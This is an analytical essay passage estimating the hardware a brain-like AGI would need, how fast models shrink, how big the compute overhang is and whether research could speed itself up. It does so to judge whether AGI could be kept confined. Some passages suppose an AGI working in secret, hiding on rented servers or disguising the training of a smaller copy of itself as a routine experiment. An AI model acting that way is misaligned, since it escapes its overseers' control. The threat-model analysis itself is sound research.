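Byrnes took his computation estimate from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and then trimmed it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for this report, which he wrote for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. The method he trusts most adds up the work of the brain's parts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), his shorter account, the main calculation is

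synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP per second

Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The upper figure of 100 FLOP per spike covers complications in how a cell responds to a signal. Carlsmith also allows 100 to a million FLOP per second per nerve cell for determining whether it fires, which gives the same range over 10¹¹ cells. He expects learning to fit within that range too, and chemical signals and other slower processes to add little.

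His other methods serve mostly as checks. One takes the computation needed to imitate a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations a second, and the brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, number of cells or something else. This gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. But neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need so much more computation that the same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith rightly gives this method little weight, because its estimates span eight powers of ten even when they all start from the retina.

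Another check uses the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits a 20-watt brain to about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second, according to one published estimate. The last method works from how much data the brain's parts send each other, and Carlsmith did not vet its numbers. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

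### Does arithmetic or memory set the limit?

The table converts these estimates into numbers of chips. By the measure Byrnes uses, an RTX 5090 does about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of the H100's speed. All speeds are peak rates.

| Requirement | RTX 5090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second (Carlsmith, low end) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, probably enough) | 10 | 1 |
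| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high end) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 GB of memory (Byrnes, 2023) | 1 | 1 |
| 100 GB (Byrnes, 2024) | 4 | 2 |
| 100 TB (one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses) | 3,125 | 1,250 |

Memory is the tighter limit for most combinations of these figures. A single H100 could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a system that needed that much would run short of memory first if it took up more than 80 GB. Arithmetic becomes the tighter limit only near 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, because the 100 H100s required would have 8 TB of memory between them. The imbalance is even greater for present language models. At 13 tokens a second, roughly the speed of human thought, Mistral's Large 4 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, a seventh of Carlsmith's lowest figure, but its weights fill 610 GB.

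Carlsmith deliberately left out memory and bandwidth, and warns that his figures therefore cannot show which computers would be sufficient. Readers of Byrnes's essay also raised memory and bandwidth as objections. One, an engineer who works on inference chips, assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses. He estimated that 48 data-centre chips could do the arithmetic, but that about 960 would be needed to hold the weights. Another calculated that if each spike requires fetching one byte, the system needs 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is the combined bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s.

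Byrnes replies that both calculations assume the chip must copy the brain's wiring. Several neighbouring synapses may together store a single connection. The brain may also repeat the same knowledge in many places because each synapse both stores and computes, whereas a chip can keep one copy and use it everywhere.

The strongest objection to this reply is that a compact store usually takes more computation to search than a bulky one, so squeezing the brain's knowledge into 100 GB might push the computation far above 10¹⁴. Byrnes attributes this argument to the researcher Jacob Cannell, who estimates that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. Byrnes tests the argument by comparing one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, with a third of a second's work by the brain's language areas, which comes to 3 × 10¹² FLOP. If bulky storage saved the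 brain computation, the brain should need less than GPT-3, but by these figures it needs ten times more.

One of the critics repeated this calculation with different assumptions and found the two about equal. He pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. On that view, the extra synapses allow the brain to learn quickly from little data, and a system that had finished learning could do without many of them, though an AGI that had to keep learning on the job could not, or not as easily. The comparison is too rough to settle the matter, since it depends on what counts as one thought, but it weakens the case for a byte per synapse.

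### What the brain proves

Carlsmith illustrates the limits of this kind of argument with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and finds an old one there. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but a better engineer might use fewer, and the count does not teach anyone how to build a bridge. Likewise, the brain's budget is an upper bound on the minimum needed, and it is useful only to someone who has the right software.

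Researchers are a long way from having that software. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Byrnes's main doubt is related: researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and reach AGI anyway by using far more hardware. AGI on a gaming computer would then be possible in principle, but every AGI that anyone knew how to build would need a thousand times more hardware.

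Byrnes replies that the design must be fairly simple. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole surface, and that the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. Human brains also evolved from those of other apes in a short time, and humans then invented farming, science and rockets without further changes to the brain's design. Critics say that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answers that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, may also have a short proof, yet nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize.

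That answer explains why the method could still be undiscovered, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to discover it soon, because even a short program can be very hard to find. The genome argument also covers only the learning algorithm. A newborn cannot do physics, and an adult's knowledge takes up far more space than the instructions for acquiring it.

The implications for self-optimisation depend on which kind of AI becomes AGI first. Byrnes does not think language models will become AGI by his definition. He expects a different, brain-like system, which might come from a university or a start-up, since researchers try out far more ideas on small machines than on huge ones. In that case the first AGI might never have needed a data centre, and shrinking it would hardly matter. If language models do become AGI, the first one will have an enormous set of weights, and the brain shows only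 that some much smaller design exists. To reach that design, the system would have to invent and train a new kind of AI, which would take a research programme rather than just optimising its own code.

The 2025 essay goes further than the first and claims that a single gaming card would probably be enough to train such a system from scratch. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second add up to 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. With 240 cards, a developer could do the same computation in a month. This claim has much less support than the one about running a system, because it requires a learning method as good as the brain's, whereas a finished system could have been produced by a far more wasteful training run.

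### Facts take up room

A language model can be studied more directly than a brain, and experiments on such models suggest a limit of another kind. Reasoning may compress well, but a fact that follows from nothing else has to be stored somewhere. If a university could have opened in any of 500 years, the right year takes 9 bits, and no cleverness will reduce that. The minimum size of a model that knows a given set of facts is therefore

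parameters ≥ bits of information ÷ bits stored per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model can memorise per parameter. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the bits in a 16-bit weight therefore hold no facts, which fits with how little performance models lose when their weights are reduced to 4 bits. A model that had memorised 3.6 bits per parameter would lose some of that information if its weights were reduced to 2 bits.

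Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter when models had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a fixed model, and reports at least 2 bits per parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) says an earlier study with invented facts also found 2 bits. The main table of capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues covers models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying any of these figures to a system with a trillion is a large extrapolation.

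Even so, they show that 100 GB of information takes more than 100 GB of memory. If weights are stored at 4 bits and the rounding destroys no facts, a network that holds 3.6 bits of information per parameter would need 222 billion parameters, which take up 111 GB. A network that holds 2 bits per parameter would need 200 GB, and one that holds 0.8 bits would need 500 GB. If the brain holds 100 GB, as Byrnes now allows, a language model with the same knowledge would need between four and sixteen RTX 5090s. With his original figure of 10 GB, it would need one or two.

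By a common estimate, the skill that developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles every three and a half months. Bojie Li, of the company Pine AI, tested whether newer models also store facts more efficiently. He wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure people, places and institutions and put them to open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's size predicted its score well. Among models of equal size, the share of correct answers rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He calculates that it would have risen by 1.3 points a month if facts had become as compressible as skills.

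For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number of active parameters did. Knowledge thus depends on total size, which determines how much memory a model takes up, and using fewer weights per token does not reduce that memory. The fit between score and size probably looks somewhat better than it really is, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. The flat trend over time is harder to explain this way, though it comes from one author's test and has not yet been repeated.

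But a general system does not have to know everything. Li cites a study estimating that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters, the size of Large 4. A model could instead keep the database on a disk and search it. Li also cites work in which models that looked up little-known facts succeeded where memory alone failed. Searching takes time and the results take up space in the context, but disks are cheap.

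The system still has to hold enough knowledge to search well and use what it finds. Someone with a chemistry reference book but no knowledge of chemistry may not know what to look up. Nobody has measured how many parameters this working knowledge takes, or how many reasoning takes once the trivia is removed. Byrnes thinks people outperform AI mainly at tasks they do not yet know how to do, because they can work them out. If he is right, the need to store facts sets a firm minimum on model size only for a system that has to work without a disk.

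### Hardware that is already there

If a program suddenly needed much less hardware, it could run on chips that people had bought for other purposes. This stock of usable hardware is called a compute overhang. For a system that fits on one RTX 4090, the overhang includes gaming computers. Byrnes reported in January 2023 that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold, mostly to individuals. That figure covers only one model in its first months on the market, so the number of suitable computers today must be far higher.

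Data centres hold most of the rest, which came to about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to a count The Decoder reported. An H100 has twelve times the arithmetic speed of an RTX 4090 but only 3.3 times its memory and bandwidth, so it could do the work of three RTX 4090s. The table assumes every H100-equivalent has an H100's memory, which is only roughly true, and that each copy has its own weights.

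| Hardware for one copy | Copies on 15 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 45 million |
| Two H100s (100 GB) | 7.5 million |
| Eight H100s (Large 4) | 1.9 million |
| 64 H100s (10 trillion parameters at 4 bits) | 230,000 |
| 1,250 H100s (100 TB) | 12,000 |

Byrnes expects existing chips to be able to run hundreds of millions of AGIs. Dividing the world's computing capacity of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second by his estimate of 10¹⁴ per AGI gives 150 million, but applying his later memory limit reduces this to 7.5 million.

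Many agents can share one copy of a large model's weights. At 200 agents for every 128 H100s, the 10-trillion-parameter model could run as 23 million agents worldwide. Shrinking the model may therefore add fewer agents in a data centre than the table suggests, though it would let people run the model in far more places. Sharing becomes harder if every agent keeps learning and changes its own weights, as Byrnes expects, but each agent might be able to store what it learns in a separate adapter. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 100 million parameters could store 25 MB, which is 23 days of learning at Byrnes's figure of 100 bits a second.

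The size of the overhang also affects whether it would be safer to reach AGI sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that it would be, partly because less spare hardware would exist when AGI arrived. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that argument, because gaming cards are already everywhere. But if one copy needs 1,250 H100s, a delay still matters. If the world's stock of AI chip memory grew 2.6-fold in a year, as peak arithmetic capacity recently did, the number of possible copies would rise from 12,000 to about 31,000.

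## How far and how fast self-optimisation could go

An AGI that needed 1,250 H100s when it first ran might need far fewer a few years later. The timing depends on how quickly AI software improves and whether the AGI can speed up that improvement by working on the software itself.

The idea that a machine could speed up its own improvement goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI", a program that starts with modest abilities and gains more by rewriting its own code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising, and perhaps inventing, the term "recursive self-improvement".

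Sceptics often answer that hardware would hold such a machine back, because it could not build better chips fast enough. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether progress could run away through software improvements alone, with the hardware unchanged. It calls this a software intelligence explosion. This possibility matters most for confinement, because better software could let an AGI run on less hardware without anyone building a new chip.

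### When research speeds itself up

Eth and Davidson analyse what happens once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

A toy model in the report shows how these forces interact. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed grows by half with each doubling, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months. If the number triples each time, from two to six to eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3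 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

The balance comes down to one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. Compared with the doubling before it, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. With *r* = 0.7, that is 35% longer each time, and with *r* = 3 it is 37% shorter. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

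The estimates of *r* come from periods when people did the research. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers publishing in the field. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers' computing power for experiments grew each year. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays fixed and society does not prevent it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*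 (2026) cites newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, also based on historical data.

The correction for fixed hardware makes the most difference, because it changes a range that starts at 1 into one that extends both below and above 1. The correction is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### How fast models have become cheaper

Human researchers already make models cheaper every year. Estimates of the rate run from about twofold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

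The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in pretraining fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A simpler check gives a similar result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite two estimates for all stages of training together, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

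Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measure ability more broadly. They combined results from 38 tests into one scale and compared each model's position on it with the computation used to train the model. Ability rises by *k* whenever the natural logarithm of the computation rises by 1, and better algorithms add a further amount *a* each year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

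e^(*a*/*k*)

With *a* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, this is about sixfold. But *k* comes from only three families of Llama models, and their results range from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, whose abilities come partly from the computation used to train their teacher models.

The highest figures come from tracking the least training computation that any model has needed to reach a given score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, informal estimates put the yearly fall at 16-fold for the median score level and nearly 60-fold for a weighted average. Estimates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the average is very rough. These figures include gains from distillation and longer reasoning, and probably some from training models to do well on the tests. They measure how quickly others can catch up with a leading model,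 and catching up is easier than being first to find a better method.

None of these rates directly measures how quickly the hardware needed to run a model shrinks. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If a better method achieves the same ability with half the parameters and half the tokens, training computation falls fourfold, but the computation needed to run the model halves. If all progress were of this kind, a threefold yearly fall in training computation would make models only 1.7 times smaller each year.

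Other improvements change the computing resources needed for only training or only running a model, or reduce one while increasing the other. Quantisation reduces the resources needed to run a finished model but not those needed to train it. By one estimate, reasoning models gain as much ability as they would from ten times more pretraining, but they write much longer answers, which take more computing to produce. Eth and Davidson expect these differences to roughly cancel out, and estimate that training and running efficiency each double about every six months, or quadruple every year. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. They have no equally direct comparison for language models.

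The "densing law" comes closer to measuring the memory a model needs. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's density as its ability per parameter, so a model that matches a reference model twice its size has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months in a fit to 29 open-source base models. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 12-fold a year. Bojie Li found no such trend for stored facts, and attributes the gains on reasoning tests to better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures. The densing trend comes from separately trained models, so it doesn't show that an existing model can be shrunk at this rate.

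### Years to a given reduction

If the hardware needed must fall by a factor *N*, and it falls by a factor *f* each year, then

years = ln(*N*) ÷ ln(*f*)

The table shows how long a 1,000-fold reduction would take at each rate.

| Quantity that falls | Yearly factor | Years to a 1,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining computation for a given accuracy | 3 | 6.3 |
| Computation for training or running, as Eth and Davidson estimate it | 4 | 5.0 |
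| Training computation for a given ability, as Ho and colleagues estimate it | 6 | 3.9 |
| Computation for all stages of training, higher estimate | 10 | 3.0 |
| Parameters for a given score, under the densing law | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| Least training computation for a given score, highest average | 60 | 1.7 |

An AGI might not have to shrink very much to run outside a large data centre. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at 4 bits, so it would have to shrink about eightfold to fit on a server with eight H100s and 156-fold to fit on one RTX 5090 gaming card. Under the densing law, this would take ten months for the server and two years for the gaming card. If models shrank only 1.7-fold a year, it would take nearly four years for the server and about nine for the card. Both estimates assume a constant rate, and the need to store facts could end the trend much earlier.

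### What an AGI would add

Eth and Davidson guess that if AI systems took over the research, the doubling time for efficiency might fall from six months to one or two. A 1,000-fold reduction is about ten doublings, which would take five years at the present pace and 10 to 20 months at the faster one. These figures again assume a constant pace, but progress could then speed up or slow down, depending on *r*. The next table combines the two formulas, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

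| *r* | Time to a 1,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 5 months |
| 2 | 3 months |

The range that Eth and Davidson think most likely, 0.5 to 2, therefore gives timescales from about three months to most of a century. Even the slowest case starts with a 32-fold reduction in the first 31 months. That would let the 10-trillion-parameter model run on one server instead of eight, but not on a gaming card.

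These times also assume that the researchers use every gain to make the system smaller. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would, but such an ability doesn't reduce the hardware that one copy needs. Companies have generally preferred to use better training methods to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones.

The calculation also assumes a workforce of perhaps millions of copies, which only the owner of a large cluster could normally assign to research. An AGI working in secret on 128 H100s could run perhaps 200 10-trillion-parameter agents, fewer than the number of people at many AI companies. It would therefore probably shrink much faster as an approved company project than on its own.

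Even the company's workforce might be less productive than its size would imply. The first AI systems to match human experts may have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people, although the thinking time they need should fall quickly afterwards.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the new researchers would have to wait for their results.

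How much this would slow them down depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate this from data on AI companies. In their basic model, research labour and computation are strong substitutes, so a company short of chips can compensate with more or better researchers. In their other model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Labour and computation are then needed in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The data are too limited to show which model is right, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

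Past discoveries needed surprisingly little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 chip at peak speed could do the same arithmetic in eleven hours.

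A limit of eight H100s per researcher would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations equal to the computation that trained GPT-2. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they only changed how chips carry out the same mathematics, but some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

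These figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each innovation built on, and many of the larger tests that confirmed it. The computation used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. But Barnett points out that researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

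Eth and Davidson make a similar argument for AI researchers, who could plan each experiment more carefully, catch errors before running it and stop it once the result was clear. Better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, so small tests can sometimes stand in for large ones. But the most capable models keep growing, and researchers may no longer learn much about them from small tests.

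This objection is weaker when the goal is a smaller model. An AGI trying to fit itself onto one server could test its ideas on models of roughly the size it was aiming for, so it would not need to experiment with anything larger than itself.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can miss important improvements, because some methods help much more when the training budget is large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements. Most reduced the computation needed by less than half, and the combined gain was under tenfold. Adding generous estimates for the improvements they couldn't test raised the total to only 76-fold.

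Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gap of about 350-fold. The other change is a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, which contributes a further factor of 3.7. Including smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

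*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale made a small model 3.5 times more efficient to train, while the transformer's estimated gain at large scale is 10-fold to 50-fold. Some methods look useless when researchers first test them. Multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache, drew little attention in 2019 because the small test models had memory to spare, but it became important as models grew.

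If the largest gains appear only as training budgets grow, progress could slow sharply once the hardware stops growing. But this would mainly affect new discoveries, since a model small enough for a gaming card can already benefit from known ones. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, over 20 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues use, so such a model would get the full advantage of the transformer.

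The transformer's history also suggests that researchers can recognise a major advance before they use it at full scale. Its inventors had one machine with eight chips. Another estimate puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 20-fold to 50-fold with about 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, which is less than the inventors used in total. Davidson argues more generally that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest ones. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. An AGI hiding on a few rented servers would not have that much hardware, though a company's AGI would.

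### Training the replacement

Most large reductions in size require a new training run, so an AGI might need a big cluster to produce a version of itself that could run without one. Even distilling Large 4 into a model that runs on one gaming card would occupy sixteen H100s for at least about ten weeks, and a larger teacher would need more chips just to hold its weights.

Training time could also slow an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI researchers would have to wait for the next one to finish training. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If the first run takes *T* months and each later run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, then even an unlimited number of runs takes no more than

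*T* ÷ (1 − *k*)

months. With a first run of two months, this is 20 months for *k* = 0.9 and 8 months for *k* = 0.75. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from the first fully automated research to superhuman AI up to three times longer. The gains spent on shorter runs are not available for better models, however, and there is no guarantee that the runs could keep getting shorter.

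Improvements such as better prompts, better tools and brief additional training can make a model more useful on the same hardware without a long training run, but they don't shrink the file that holds its weights. Quantisation shrinks the file, but only by a limited factor.

An AGI that needs a cluster only to train a smaller version of itself is less confined than one that needs a cluster to run, because it would need the cluster only once. Its owner might well train the smaller version anyway, since companies already sell smaller, cheaper versions of their models. If the AGI had to train it secretly on sixteen chips, it would use 0.016% of a 100,000-chip cluster, and the job might look like one more experiment among thousands.

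### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough for the process to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves with more research, how much research increases with better AI, and how much AI improves with greater efficiency. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

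They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, a one-point rise in the index would need to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be, though it seems to be getting stronger. The calculation is rough because people can misjudge their own productivity and the companies don't publish how much computing power their AI systems use for research.

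AI capabilities may also improve faster for reasons unrelated to this loop. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. Reasoning models rose to prominence several months later, and Ho and colleagues think they explain why a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Human researchers developed those models, so faster progress in the future would not by itself prove that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

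An acceleration could also be brief if AI improved only part of the work. If two necessary steps take equal effort and AI cuts the effort for one of them by a factor of 1,000, the total effort falls by only about half. AI may help most with work that is easy to check, such as writing faster kernels, but the chip's peak speed limits those gains. Better model designs could bring much larger gains, but they take far longer to test.

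*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology, which can increase the amount of research that AI does per chip or let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. In its model, research tasks cannot easily replace one another, so running more copies of an AI helps less and less while some tasks still need people. An AGI as capable as a skilled researcher would largely remove that limit, though the model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and training.

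Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. This could weaken confinement even if it had little effect on the economy, because a system would not need to be better at business or laboratory work to find a way to run on less hardware.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Greater efficiency helps the owners of large clusters as well as people with little hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, because it costs less each year. The performance effect lets everyone achieve more with the same budget. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone who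 spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better model than in 2017.

Their model applies to training, but the same reasoning holds for running a finished system. If an AGI needed 1,000 chips and software became 1,000 times more efficient, someone with one chip could run a copy. But a company with 100,000 chips could by then run 100,000 copies instead of 100, or use the gain to build something more capable. The small owner would still be some years behind the company.

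Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors in computing power and to spread later. These leaders stay ahead even if everyone can use the same improvements, because they spend more on computing power. Their advantage may grow, since they have been increasing that spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can avoid the cost of training it.

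A lead is also worth less where extra ability stops making much difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one now has almost no advantage. Some harmful uses of AI may work the same way. A system able to design a dangerous pathogen remains dangerous even if a large company has a stronger one. The company could use its system to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws in software. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may work much less well in biotechnology, where attacking could be far easier than defending.

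## Running capable models on home computers and scattered devices

A person with one gaming card has to wait until someone publishes a model that is good enough and small enough to run on it. Woods's MacBook avoided the size limit by keeping most of the weights on disk. A large model can also be split across several machines, which can be cheap. In October 2026 Anthropic reported running a model with 26 billion parameters on fifteen television boxes.

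### One gaming card, six to twelve months behind

Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any size, using releases up to August 2025. The gaming-card models reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later. The top gaming card at the time, the RTX 5090, cost under $2,500.

Epoch AI first estimated the largest model that would fit in each graphics card's memory, assuming 4-bit weights, a context of 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB of working space for the software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then chose the strongest open-weight models under each limit, fitted one line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

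| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers | 12.4 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% the following July. In an older pair, GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 36% a year later. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Gemma 2, though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. That is a much faster fall than the densing law's 12-fold a year, but it is a single pair, and GPT-4 may have been far larger than it needed to be.

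Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since developers cannot prepare for the exact questions people will ask there, and the lag is nearly twice as long as on the other three measures. However, the small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena and the frontier models 80, so the gap was closing.

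The 8,000-token context is also short for current work. Some reasoning models were already averaging 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate for the key-value cache from 6.6 to 15 GB. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. For agents on long tasks, the models that fit are smaller than the headline figure implies, and the lag is presumably longer.

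Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag for open-weight models of any size at 5 to 22 months. If both estimates are about right, most of the delay comes from waiting for someone to publish a sufficiently capable model, and the need to run it on a gaming card adds little. If an AGI's developer and its rivals all kept their weights secret, the AGI might not reach home computers on this schedule even if the hardware could run it.

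### Short questions and long jobs

*Intelligence Per Watt*, a Stanford study by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, measured how much of people's ordinary use small models can already handle. It tested more than 20 models on a million queries, including real ChatGPT conversations, and counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. Where a question had no single right answer, another language model judged whether the local model's reply was at least as good as a frontier model's. Local models answered 88.7% of the queries correctly.

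The study's main measure is

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw

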